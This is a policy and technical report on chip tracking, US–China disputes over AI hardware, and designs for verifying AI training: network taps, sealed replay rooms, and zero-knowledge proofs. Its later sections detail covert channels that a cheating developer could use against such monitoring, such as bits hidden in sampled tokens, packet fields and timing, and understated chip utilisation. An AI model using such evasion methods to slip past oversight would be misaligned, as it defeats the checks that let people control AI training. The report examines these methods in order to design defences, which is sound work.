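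In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor the performance of their chips across several data centres. The company confirmed to Reuters that the software could indicate which country a chip was in, but would not discuss whether it could prevent smuggling. Because the software serves the customer, it is of limited use against a customer who smuggles chips, unless someone else notices when its reports stop.

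According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Foster then told *MIT Technology Review* that Nvidia representatives who worked with him on technical questions had privately reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this". They never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked for confirmation.

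Foster is an advocate for the bill and the only named source for the conversation. But his account is plausible, because Nvidia's recent chips already sign challenges for attestation, and a location check mainly adds a clock and servers in known places. His account also doesn't entirely contradict the trade association, since smaller chipmakers might struggle to build a location check even if Nvidia can, and Nvidia's might still be easy to defeat.

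At the Senate hearing, Huang said he believed that people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia's chips. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he described Fleet Intelligence as a technology the company had deployed "to help detect and prevent chip smuggling". He added that no company could stop smuggling alone and that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them. Nvidia has also created the posts of chief compliance officer and vice president of global intelligence, and its board has set up a committee on export controls.

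In 19 months, Nvidia went from denying that there was evidence of smuggling to promoting its own software against it. But Huang's written statement did not endorse a legal duty to track chips. A voluntary tool lets Nvidia and its customers decide what to report, whereas under the bill the government would set the standard and receive reports of failures.

### Security risks

Nvidia's slogan raises the fear that attackers will eventually exploit any function an outsider can reach. In the law journal note *Chip Wall*, Shao (2026) criticizes the bill on cybersecurity grounds but allows that it may be well intended. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, replies in *The Chip Security Act* that the bill explicitly forbids backdoors, kill switches and spyware. But the clause the group quotes only bars interpreting the bill as requiring such functions. This would stop the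 Commerce Department from ordering a kill switch but wouldn't by itself stop a chipmaker from adding one.

A timed challenge gives an outsider very little power. The chip signs a random number, which doesn't reveal the weights or training data or let the outsider switch the chip off. Nvidia already has much more power, because it holds the signing key and could approve a firmware update that disabled a chip, and the bill would not change that.

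Some risk would remain. Software that answers an outside server has to accept messages from the internet, and any flaw in it could let attackers in. An intelligence service that obtained the records would also learn where the most valuable computers are. Owners of military or other sensitive sites might refuse to connect their chips at all. The CAIS Action Fund mentions audits as an option for these sites. Audits avoid the network risk but require letting auditors into the building.

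### Foreign sales and costs

Some industry groups fear that buyers abroad will avoid American chips that report to Washington. Chinese regulators have already questioned Nvidia about hidden functions, but the same defence bill would cut Chinese buyers off from the best American chips with or without tracking. The sales at risk from tracking are therefore mostly in other countries, where customers might choose a Chinese chip or wait for one made in their own country.

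Supporters expect tracking to help exports, because the US government would have less reason to restrict sales to Malaysia or Indonesia if it could check that chips stayed there. The companies that signed the June letter strongly dispute that tracking would hurt exports. In a letter to the Commerce Department, Senator Tom Cotton's office (2025) proposed testing anti-diversion software and firmware in Malaysia and giving shipments with such protection priority at customs. Both sides could be right, since tracking should help sales where the main obstacle is an American licence and hurt them where it is the buyer's distrust of the United States. Nobody has yet sold chips under such a mandate, so there are no sales figures to settle the matter.

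The cost would depend heavily on the method. Challenging 10 million chips once a day would mean about 116 challenges a second, which a few servers could easily handle. Following up on chips that don't answer would take far more work. If one chip in 200 were out of service on a given day, 50,000 chips would fail to answer, almost all for innocent reasons. Companies would need staff to sort these cases, and the Commerce Department would need staff to handle the remaining reports. Audits avoid most false alarms but require people to travel to every site and count the chips.

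### What tracking would add to enforcement

The scale of smuggling suggests that export paperwork isn't enough. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, an interview about CSET's report on location checks, Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. FDD Action (2026), a group that lobbies for the bill, points to a Reuters report that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model on smuggled Blackwell chips. In March 2026, the US Justice Department charged three people with conspiring to send $2.5 billion worth of AI chips to China.

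Location checks would mainly help by revealing a diversion sooner. Suppose a dishonest buyer receives 2,000 chips a month and sends them all to China. With annual audits, the seller could deliver 24,000 chips before anyone noticed, whereas weekly location checks would give it reason to stop after the first shipment. The checks would not recover those 2,000 chips, which would keep working in China, and they would do nothing about chips smuggled before the law took effect.

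Foster wants to close the first of these gaps. He plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require advanced GPUs to have a licence to operate, which would have to be verified before a chip could connect. This resembles the expiring licences that researchers have proposed for AI treaties. It would also revive fears of a kill switch, and those fears would be more justified than before.

Location checks also can't show who is using a chip. At the hearing, Scott cited reports that Chinese developers were remotely using American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). These chips would pass any location check. The US government is addressing remote use through separate rules. In November, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (Select Committee on the CCP, 2026) welcomed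 a rule that blocks Chinese AI companies from such access, and the defence bill would require a licence for remote use above a certain scale. Enforcing these rules depends on cloud companies knowing who their customers are.

### From tracking chips to monitoring training

The dispute has weakened one objection to a wider duty to monitor training, namely that chipmakers can't add security functions to existing products. Nvidia has already deployed its own monitoring software and, if Foster is right, considers mandatory location checks feasible. But monitoring training would be a bigger technical step than the bill's supporters have asked for. A chip answers a location challenge by signing one random number, whereas recording training would require the snapshots and transcripts of Shavit's design. Every objection about spyware and trade secrets would also apply more strongly to monitoring training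 than to location checks.

The pace of legislation is also discouraging. Lawmakers took 19 months to go from the first bill to the defence bill's final text. If the one-year deadline survives, the simplest check could come 31 months after they first proposed it, and only for newly exported chips. They also answered industry's objections by allowing audits and company certificates in place of a function on the chip. A similar compromise in a law on training could leave developers certifying their own training runs, which would be little use against one that intended to cheat.

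Lawmakers who support tracking may not support limits on AI. Scott described a race for AI that the United States must win. The committee's senior Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, wants to restrain AI development, but she told the hearing that Americans agree on keeping the technology from China's military whatever they think of AI regulation. The bill has broad support because it restricts a rival. A requirement to monitor training would also restrict American companies, and many of the same lawmakers could oppose it.

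The bill covers only chips that companies export or transfer abroad. Most of the world's AI computing capacity is in the United States, and the bill would not cover those chips, which China would most want to check under a treaty. It also gives foreign governments no role in the checks, so even if the bill succeeded completely, that would not be evidence that rival states could agree on shared checks.

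The committee's version allows but does not require the Commerce Department to keep a record of the location and user of every exported advanced chip. Rehman wants the record to be compulsory, partly because it could later help verify an international agreement. It would provide part of the register that random inspections need, but the department would have to add chips in the United States, and China would have to register its own.

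## How China and other governments have responded

China objected to tracking functions in American AI chips before any law required them. On 31 July 2025, twelve weeks after senators introduced the Chip Security Act, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor security risks" in its H20 chip. Nvidia had designed the H20 for the Chinese market to comply with American export restrictions, according to Caixin's *CX Briefing* (2025).

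### The case against the H20

China's cyberspace regulator gave two grounds for summoning Nvidia over the H20 chip, according to a statement quoted by TRT World. It said that American lawmakers had called for exported chips to have tracking and location functions, and that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technologies were mature. Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025) reported that the regulator required Nvidia to explain itself and submit "relevant proof materials" under China's laws on network security, data security and personal information.

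The regulator did not name the experts or publish any test of an H20. Fortune (2025) reports that Nvidia told the Associated Press its chips had no backdoors for remote access or control. Even Chinese commentators who welcomed the summons spoke of backdoors only as a possibility. In CTILS's *Experts* (2025), Pan Helin, an adviser to China's industry ministry, discussed what would follow "if" the chips really had backdoor risks.

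Neither ground is good evidence about the H20. Lawmakers who want future chips to have a tracking function presumably think current ones lack it, and a technology can be mature without being in a particular product. Still, the worry has some basis. Nvidia could sign a harmful update, although the owner would normally have to install it.

The regulator also asked Nvidia to prove that a chip contains nothing hidden, which no chipmaker can do. A government that sets this standard can keep a foreign chip under suspicion for as long as it likes, and it could do the same with a chip with treaty firmware.

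### Buying fewer foreign chips

Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's chips. Bloomberg reported in August 2025 that they had urged companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work. In September the Financial Times reported that the Cyberspace Administration had told large technology companies to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip made for China. In November Reuters reported guidance that new data centres with state funding should use only Chinese AI chips, and that projects less than 30% complete should remove any foreign ones. These accounts relied on unnamed sources, so the exact terms are uncertain.

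A year later, Chinese companies were still buying little. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that the H200 was the most advanced Nvidia chip China could buy under licence, and that there had been "a paucity of orders" for it while China built up its own chip industry (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

Fear of backdoors would explain these limits, but so would a wish to give Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers a protected market. The motive matters for verification because a chip that both countries could examine might change Chinese policy if the concern is mostly security, but if it is mostly industrial, Beijing would prefer Chinese chips even to American ones it knew were safe. Both motives are probably at work, and the public record doesn't show which is stronger.

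China's public statements in 2026 were mainly about trade. In July, senators prepared to add the Chip Security Act and two other export control bills to the annual defence bill. In response, Liu Chang, a spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in Washington, objected to "inserting negative content about China", warned of damage to global supply chains, and told the United States to stop "politicising, weaponising and ideologising" trade and technology (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). In the quoted remarks, Liu doesn't mention backdoors, although one of the bills would require the kind of function that the Cyberspace Administration had complained about.

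In November the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in other countries. China's Ministry of Commerce called this an abuse of export controls and threatened countermeasures, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). China objects both to possible American controls inside the chips and to being denied the chips. These objections are consistent, because a country can want access to the best hardware without wanting to depend on it.

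### The Trusted Platform Module precedent

China has already had a dispute over a security chip whose standard American companies led. AMD, Hewlett-Packard, IBM, Intel and Microsoft founded the Trusted Computing Group in 2003 to develop the standard for the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), the chip that records which software a computer has loaded. Version 1.2 of the standard required RSA for signatures and SHA-1 for hashes. Both algorithms were American, and the National Security Agency had designed SHA-1.

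The Trusted Platform Module (TPM) conflicted with Chinese rules from 1999, which barred organizations and individuals from using encryption products made abroad. Computer makers often sold machines in China with the TPM disabled or missing. In December 2007, China's encryption regulator published the specification for a national alternative, the Trusted Cryptography Module. It does much the same job as the TPM but uses Chinese algorithms: SM2 for signatures, SM3 for hashes and SM4 for encryption.

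The Trusted Computing Group included the Chinese algorithms SM2, SM3 and SM4 in TPM 2.0, which became an international standard in 2015. TPM 2.0 gives each algorithm an identifying number and lets manufacturers choose which ones to include, so a Chinese company can build a chip that accepts the same commands as an American one but uses Chinese cryptography.

A TPM 2.0 chip can also keep two sets of records. Each time the computer loads a program, the chip can update one register using the American hash SHA-256 and another using China's SM3. Someone who suspects a weakness in SHA-256 can check the SM3 register instead.

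A shared firmware standard for AI chips could use both American and Chinese cryptographic algorithms. The firmware could compute an American and a Chinese hash of each snapshot of a model's weights, so an owner substituting false weights would have to defeat both. Updates could require one signature under an American algorithm and one under China's SM2, so that a secret weakness in either would not be enough to forge an update. The chip's read-only start-up program would have to support both signature algorithms from the beginning.

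TPM 2.0 shows that China and the United States can share a technical format while choosing their own cryptography, but it didn't require either to trust the other's hardware. A Chinese bank uses a Chinese TPM to protect its own computers, and the United States doesn't rely on that chip for anything. Under an AI treaty, the United States would have to accept reports from chips in China as evidence that China was complying. Even the limited accommodation in TPM 2.0 took more than seven years from the Chinese specification to the international standard.

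### The American position on international control

The Trump administration has rejected international control of AI repeatedly and in general terms. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science office, told a United Nations meeting that the US rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI" (Axios (2025)). At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, he said AI could not lead to a brighter future under "bureaucracies and centralised control" (AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026)).

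President Trump took the same position at the UN General Assembly in September 2026, rejecting what he called a "globalist scheme" to control the technology. Less than an hour earlier, UN Secretary-General António Guterres had called for "responsible pacing" of AI (Borenstein, *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?* (2026)). A few days later, Trump said the US would not slow AI down, although some lawmakers and technology executives wanted it to. Asked about working with China, he said, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other" (*Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026)).

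The Trump administration does not appear to have said publicly whether foreign inspectors could ever enter American AI laboratories or military data centres, but its general position leaves little room for them. Even domestic checks are mostly voluntary, so the government is unlikely to make American companies submit to Chinese testers. The White House finalized a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had not released it publicly by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The leaders of six large US technology companies then signed another voluntary accord on AI, which Trump announced around the start of October (The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026)).

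### Would Washington accept its own firmware?

A treaty with China could not leave out the chips in American data centres, as the chip-tracking bill does.

The US has accepted international inspections before, with exceptions. Under an agreement in force since 1980, the International Atomic Energy Agency can inspect American civilian nuclear facilities, but the US government can exclude activities of direct national security significance. The 1998 law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds. It also forbids sending samples taken in the US to foreign laboratories.

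The US government would probably ask for a similar exception for military and intelligence computing. This exception would weaken a limit on AI training much more, because a government could move a forbidden run to an exempt military site. A site with 50,000 H100s could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP within 100 days. China would presumably demand the same exemption, and the treaty would then limit training by companies but not by either government.

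A narrower exemption could require the military to declare how many chips it had, keep each exempt site too small for a forbidden run, and let inspectors check the site's outside connections without seeing its programs. But the number and location of the chips might be secret, and such small sites would be of little use for the largest military models.

The Trump administration would almost certainly refuse firmware that China could help control or inspect, even if it wanted the same firmware on chips in China. But Trump's term ends in January 2029, and on most estimates the world's chips could not all be replaced by then, so a later president would have to decide on much of any replacement programme. A formal treaty would also need the support of two-thirds of the senators voting. An update to existing chips could come sooner, so the current administration's refusal would matter a great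 deal there.

### Countries that buy their chips

Most governments have no large AI chipmaker to regulate. By Epoch AI's figures, countries other than the US and China together have roughly 18% of the world's AI computing capacity. If the world total is 50 million H100-equivalents, that would be 9 million, far more than a forbidden training run needs. A worldwide system therefore has to include these countries, although they have had little part in designing it.

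These governments mainly fear that a supplier could cut them off. A similar argument arose over the F-35, an American fighter aircraft that many European air forces fly. In March 2025, after European politicians asked whether Washington could disable the aircraft remotely, the American office that runs the programme said there was no kill switch. The concern persisted because the aircraft also depends on American spare parts and software updates. An AI chip's owner likewise depends on its maker for security fixes, and firmware with expiring licences would make that dependence much more immediate.

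The European Union wants to rely less on foreign technology, a goal its leaders often call technological sovereignty. Under its 2023 Chips Act, the EU aims to produce 20% of the world's chips by value in 2030. The European Court of Auditors said in 2025 that the EU was very unlikely to meet this target, citing a forecast of 11.7%. In February 2025, the European Commission announced plans for AI "gigafactories", publicly supported data centres with about 100,000 advanced AI chips each.

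Europe can own a data centre without controlling the chips in it. JUPITER, a supercomputer in Germany, runs on about 24,000 Nvidia GH200 processors, and Nvidia holds the keys that sign their firmware. An AI gigafactory filled with Nvidia chips would depend on the company in the same way. European data centres would protect users from a foreign cloud provider closing their accounts, but would do little to protect them from a hostile firmware update.

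American officials have urged their partners to worry less about depending on American technology. In June 2026 Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, argued against trying to build and control every layer of the technology at home. He instead proposed "innovation sovereignty", meaning the ability to contribute to future breakthroughs (IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026)). That may be sensible economic advice, since few countries could build a competitive AI chip. But buyers who follow it would depend on American suppliers, while Washington rejects the international bodies that might give those buyers a say in how the suppliers use their power.

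Most countries that buy AI chips have no frontier training runs to hide, so they would lose little by accepting firmware that only recorded training, and it could reassure them about what the US and China were doing. They would find it much harder to accept firmware that could stop their chips unless they shared control of the keys. Some of them could bargain for that control because chipmaking depends on their companies. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, and South Korean companies supply much of the fast memory that AI chips need.

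### Missiles, uranium and AI chips

Rival states have accepted inspections of their most dangerous weapons, which is a reason for optimism about verifying AI training. New START, the last of the American and Russian missile treaties, allowed each side up to 18 on-site inspections a year. Every missile and heavy bomber had a unique identifier, much like the serial numbers in Shavit's proposed register of chips. Inspectors could count the warheads on a missile while covers hid their shape. Each government gave up some secrecy in return for learning how many weapons it faced.

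The inspection methods used in arms control treaties transfer fairly well to AI chips. Chip inspectors would also choose sites at short notice, compare serial numbers with a declared list, and try to confirm one fact without learning others. The treaties also show that two governments can exchange this kind of information without being on good terms.

New START's missile inspectors had an easier task than AI chip inspectors would. The treaty limited each side to 700 deployed missiles and bombers, whereas the world has tens of millions of AI chips, most of them in commercial use. Inspectors could also count warheads without relying on the missile's electronics, but the firmware proposal relies on evidence produced by the chip being inspected.

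The US and the Soviet Union also had roughly equal nuclear arsenals, so each gave up about as much as it gained from arms treaties. But the US has about seven times China's share of AI computing. If a treaty capped every training run at a size both countries could reach, the US would lose more, because it could no longer use its extra chips to train a larger model. If a treaty instead froze each country's stock of chips, China could not catch up. China has refused to join nuclear arms talks with the US and Russia for a similar reason, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller than theirs.

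The Non-Proliferation Treaty is closer in scale, with about 190 member states. Countries without nuclear weapons accepted inspections in return for access to civilian nuclear technology and the nuclear powers' promise to pursue disarmament. The United States could similarly offer advanced chips to countries that install the firmware. But the treaty lets five states keep nuclear weapons and doesn't require them to accept the same inspections as other members. A requirement to install firmware on every GPU would have to bind the strongest states first, since they are the ones able to train the most dangerous models.

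Both precedents also show the limits of verification. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq, a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, had run a secret nuclear weapons programme while they were checking its declared sites. The International Atomic Energy Agency then sought wider powers to look for undeclared ones. A government can use verification to check that its rival is keeping an agreement, but the agreement still depends on the rival's willingness to stay in it. Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

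The treaties suggest that governments can accept intrusive inspection when both sides expect to gain, and can protect many of their secrets while allowing it. They are weak evidence that the US and China now expect to gain from limiting AI training, or that the two countries would trust a chip to report that training.

### Talks in 2026 and the Manchester Compact

Trump and Xi discussed AI at a summit in May 2026, and officials then planned the first US-China dialogue on the subject under Trump (Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026)). At a second summit in September, the two sides agreed to set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI, and a channel for communicating about serious incidents. The White House said the dialogue would next meet by November. It was unclear which incidents would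 qualify or what each side would tell the other (Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026)).

Bessent said competition between the two countries would not affect their November agreement to keep humans involved in major military decisions. Firmware that recorded training would do little to verify this agreement, which covers how militaries use AI systems after training.

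These steps could still help with verification, because officials who regularly discuss incidents will at least have contacts and some shared vocabulary if they later want to discuss limits. So far, though, neither government has to prove that it is keeping the promises the two have exchanged.

Britain has proposed something broader. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for a "Manchester Compact" on AI, to be agreed during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Burnham wants international agreement on four points:

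- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and intervene.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly, so that governments and the public know about them.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is used for good purposes and kept away from bad actors.

Britain's AI Security Institute was to publish details of new international standards before the G20 summit in Miami in December. Burnham also offered the institute's expertise to other countries.

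The announcement does not limit training or provide for checks on chips. Its third point comes closest to verification, but does not specify who the independent experts would be or whether they could examine a foreign developer. If each country could use its own experts, the compact would be easier for Washington to accept but would give a rival much less assurance.

The G20 is a useful place to pursue the compact, because it includes the US, China and many of the countries that buy their chips. But it works by consensus, so the compact can't go further than the least willing member will accept. Trump's speech at the UN suggests that for now that member could well be the US.

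### Objections that better hardware would not remove

One way to separate technical objections from political ones is to ask whether the government would still object if everyone knew that the chip worked exactly as described.

| Objection | Could a better design meet it? |
|---|---|
| The maker could spy on the chips or send false reports. | Largely, if each bloc supplied its own security processor and inspectors could recognize an altered one. |
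| A foreign algorithm might contain a secret weakness. | Yes, by requiring algorithms from both sides. |
| Inspections would expose commercial secrets. | Partly, with hashes and a neutral site for checking transcripts. |
| A rival could switch the chips off. | Yes for firmware that only records, if hidden functions can be ruled out. No if the agreement requires chips to stop. |
| Military computing must stay secret. | Only partly, because an exemption large enough to be useful could also hide a forbidden run. |
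| The leader would give up its advantage. | No. |
| The weaker state would be held in second place. | No, although the choice of limit can make this better or worse. |
| Foreigners would help decide what a country may build. | No. Sharing the keys changes who decides but leaves each state bound by others' votes. |

Officially, the H20 dispute was about the first and fourth rows. Trump's refusal to cooperate with China belongs in the sixth row, and it would remain even if researchers built a perfect chip. Proof that the H20 was clean would not by itself give China a reason to accept limits on its AI.

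Governments sometimes give up power in exchange for something else, and access to American chips is the most obvious thing Washington could offer China. China's protest over remote access suggests that it still wants American computing power. But the offer loses value as Huawei's chips improve, and Chinese companies are already ordering few H200s. The US might have more reason to bargain if its lead shrank or an AI accident frightened its leaders, but by then it could have less to offer.

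## Verifying training without trusted chips

A forbidden training run is of little use to its owner until the finished weights, or something made with them, leave the data centre. Cankaya therefore proposes to monitor the cables that connect the chips to the outside world and make the owner account for all the data they carry. The chips can be of any make and run any firmware, because the verifier never relies on what they report.

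### From the cable to the sealed room

Cankaya explains the system by following one user's request to a model. A declared training run would go through much the same steps, with training data entering the building and checkpoints leaving it:

1. Guards, sensors and inspections ensure that data can reach or leave the chips only over monitored cables.
2. An optical splitter on each cable sends a copy of the light to a network tap, which the verifier has supplied.
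3. The tap computes a hash of each small group of data packets. It has no software and doesn't interpret the contents.
4. The hashes travel to the verifier, and another splitter gives the prover a copy. Both sides note when each hash arrives.
5. The prover stores the original traffic, along with a list of what each stretch of hashes contains, such as a file of training data or a checkpoint.
6. Weeks or months later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random. It sends its choices into a sealed room in the prover's data centre, over a link that carries data only inwards.
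7. The prover supplies the original data and the settings needed to repeat the computation.
8. The prover, the verifier and a third party each have a computer in the room. Each computer checks the data against the hashes, repeats the computation and runs the agreed tests.
9. If the computers agree, the result leaves the room. Usually this is just the list of hashes that passed. If they disagree, nothing leaves and the two sides investigate.

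Confidential data never leaves the building, even in encrypted form. The sealed room could be as small as three server racks, because its computers repeat only a small sample of the work. Each side brings its own computers, whereas Shavit's proposal needed a neutral data centre with computers that both sides trusted.

Repeating part of a training run still takes powerful AI chips, and the verifier may not have any that it trusts. Cankaya proposes giving this work to an untrusted chip controlled by a much simpler computer that the verifier built. The simple computer sends the chip the inputs but withholds the result that the prover claimed, so the chip can match that result only by doing the calculation.

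The United States and China could probably make their own simple processors for this purpose, but most other countries would have to depend on the computer of a bloc they trusted.

### Glass that both sides can inspect

Both sides must still trust the parts that direct the data. The simplest optical splitter is two glass fibres fused together, so that some of the light in one passes into the other. It has no circuits in which anyone could hide a function. Inspectors can look at it under a microscope, or replace it without warning and cut up the old one in a laboratory. Both sides must also be able to inspect the one-way links and the enclosures around the equipment.

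The network tap is more worrying for the prover, because it is a rival's device with access to confidential traffic. But the tap should send out only hashes, and the prover has the same traffic and knows the hash function. The prover can compute every hash itself and compare the results with its copy of what the tap sent, which would reveal even a single extra or altered bit.

A malicious tap could also hide a message in the timing or wavelength of its light. To prevent this, the prover converts the light into an electrical signal and sends out fresh light on its own schedule. The prover could change the hashes during this step, so another splitter returns a copy of them to the verifier's tap, which checks that they match the ones it sent.

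### The fingerprinting paper

In April 2026 Cankaya and colleagues published a detailed design for the gateway on the outside cables. Besides computing hashes, the gateway has to stop the prover from hiding data in the traffic. The sender can freely choose some of the numbers in every packet, such as the port number, which could carry about 15 secret bits for each connection that the data centre opens. The gateway overwrites these numbers with random ones.

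Neither side can choose the random numbers alone, because it could use them to send messages. Each side therefore commits to a secret number, then both reveal their numbers and the gateway combines them. The result is unpredictable as long as at least one side chose its number at random. The gateway also releases packets on a fixed schedule so that the gaps between them can't carry a message.

The largest remaining leak is through the text that models generate. Models choose words partly at random, and small rounding differences mean that a replay can't always confirm whether the model actually produced a particular word. A cheater could use this uncertainty to hide roughly 0.1 bits in each token (a word or word fragment). Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 200,000 GPUs answering users at full capacity could leak 40 megabits per second, enough to transmit a one-terabyte model in under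 three days. Fake hardware failures could leak only about 1,000 bits a day.

Exact replay would close most of this leak. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) demonstrates exact replay without changing the software that runs the model. The owner has to record the type of chip, the software versions and how many requests the chip processed together. The result is encouraging, but the demonstration used a small model and slow, unoptimized software, so it doesn't yet show that the method is practical for the largest models.

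Storing the original traffic looks affordable. For a site with 100,000 GPUs, Cankaya and colleagues put the upper limit at 1,260 petabytes a year, which would need about €22.5 million worth of hard drives. That is less than 1% of the cost of the data centre.

Almost all of these figures are calculations. The researchers did run a simulation in Python, but it handled only about 39 megabits per second, and their example site would send out 320 gigabits per second, about 8,000 times as much. Better engineering could probably close this gap, because other researchers have built devices that clean up traffic at 100 gigabits per second, and the German stock exchange uses dozens of specialized taps to record trading. But nobody has built the complete gateway and let experts attack it.

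The number of samples needed also depends on how often the prover cheats. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that if a prover misreports 0.1% of its records, 3,200 random challenges have a 96% chance of revealing it, however much traffic there is. But a prover might need to smuggle out only one model. A one-terabyte model would be less than a millionth of the example site's yearly traffic, so 3,200 challenges would have only a 0.25% chance of hitting any of it. A 90% chance would take about 2.9 million challenges a year, or 8,000 a day. Cankaya wants an automated system that can screen millions of computations a day, which would be more than enough.

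### Work that stays inside the building

A state could also train a forbidden model in a monitored data centre and use it there, so that only the model's answers would have to get out. Cankaya thinks it is realistic to hold hidden communication below a few kilobits per second, but not to eliminate it. At one kilobit per second, sending out a one-terabyte model would take about 250 years. The same leak could carry around 20 words of text every second, which is plenty for a list of security flaws in a rival's computers. Monitoring the outside cables therefore protects much better against sending a forbidden model out than against using it on site.

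One remedy is to account for the chips' time. If the declared work would have kept the chips fully occupied, there was no time left for a secret run. But it is hard to know how fast the chips could have worked. Suppose a site has 100,000 H100s that reach 40% of their peak speed, and the owner claims they reach only 35%. The owner could then hide a run of 4.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP over 100 days.

The verifier could also fill the chips' memory with random data and ask for pieces of it at unpredictable moments. A chip secretly storing a model would have no room for all the random data. Cankaya estimates that filling the memory of a group of connected servers would take tens of minutes, during which they could do no other work.

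Taps on the cables between the chips would give more direct evidence, because a large training run constantly sends data over them. These cables carry far more traffic than the ones leaving the building. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya lists unsolved questions about tapping them, including whether the light would need amplifying after a splitter divides it, and recommends starting with a demonstration on inference alone. The system is thus least developed for catching a training run while it is under way, which is the task that matters most here.

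### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof can show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose you have a red ball and a green ball, and a colour-blind friend believes they are identical. Your friend hides them, either swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again. You say whether they have changed places. If you are right 20 times in a row, the chance of doing that by guessing is about one in a million. Your friend now knows that the balls differ, but not which one is red.

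For AI training, the statement would be that a certain procedure, applied to certain data and starting weights, produced certain later weights. The verifier would have only hashes of the procedure, data and weights, and a proof of the statement. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) explains that such proofs don't depend on trusted hardware but take a lot of computation to produce. A system called zkLLM took 13 minutes on an Nvidia A100 to prove one pass of text through a model with 13 billion weights. Training requires millions of passes through much larger models, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* reported an estimate that proving all of it would multiply its cost by about 500,000.

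Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, a proposal from June 2026, avoid most of this cost by proving only random samples:

1. Before training, the developer publishes hashes of its procedure, data and starting weights.
2. At every training step, the chips compute hashes of some of their intermediate results. Taps on the cables between servers separately record hashes of the traffic.
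3. The verifier picks a step and some random numbers within it.
4. The developer repeats that step and produces a proof that the chosen numbers match the earlier hashes and follow from the correct arithmetic.

If the verifier checks 4,605 randomly chosen numbers in a table of results, it is almost certain to notice an error that affects at least 1% of the table. The proofs can also enforce a FLOP limit. Each one includes a running total of the computation, and the developer can't produce a valid proof once the total passes the limit.

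Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that verification would add roughly 2–10%, or $2 million to $10 million, to the cost of a $100 million training run like that of Meta's Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion weights. Most of this would pay for making the training exactly repeatable, which slowed the training of a much smaller model by 1.6–8.2% in their tests on eight H100s. The proofs would cost much less. Proving one complete training step would cost about $14,000, and a sensible mixture of large and small checks over the whole run would cost about $326,000.

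They expect a deployable proof of concept within about 36 months, compared with six to ten years for special-purpose verification chips. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the chips' delay, because the longer estimate includes manufacturing, certification and installation across whole clusters, while the shorter one ends with a proof of concept.

The proposal lists 13 unsolved problems. The riskiest concerns backpropagation, the calculation that determines how each weight should change. Nobody has produced a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation for a full language model in the arithmetic that GPUs actually use, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues would have to redesign their system if such a proof turned out to be impossible. They also need a reliable way to match the traffic on the cables to the numbers in the model, and a faster way to make one part of training repeatable, since current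 methods can slow that part by 23–82%.

The design covers only the pretraining of dense models, which use all their weights for every token. It doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning, training spread over several data centres, or mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. It therefore leaves out much of what developers now do to build their best models.

These proofs still need the taps. Without an independent record of the traffic, a developer could invent hashes for a harmless run while its chips did something else. Early users could replace the taps with network cards that sign their own reports, but they would then have to trust the cards' manufacturer. *Training Witnesses* (2026) describes a different method that relies on hashing steps that take little compute, but it assumes that the developer can't tamper with the program that records the evidence,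 which is doubtful when the developer is a state that owns the computers.

Cankaya treats zero-knowledge proofs as a fallback that could one day replace the sealed room, but they may be useful for inference much sooner. In a fleet of 200,000 GPUs running models of zkLLM's size, 100 GPUs could produce enough proofs each day to show with 95% confidence that less than 0.028% of requests broke the rules.

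### The designs side by side

The times and costs in this table are mostly designers' estimates or targets, because nobody has run any of the three systems at full scale.

| | Firmware that records training | Monitored cables and a sealed room | Zero-knowledge proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to deploy | Perhaps months for an update to recent chips; four years or more if it needs new hardware | Weeks or months to install, after engineers have built and tested the equipment | About 36 months to a proof of concept |
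| Cost | About 1% of training speed if snapshots are quick, plus inspections | Target: under 10% of the cost of the monitored hardware, ideally under 1% | About 2–10% of the cost of training |
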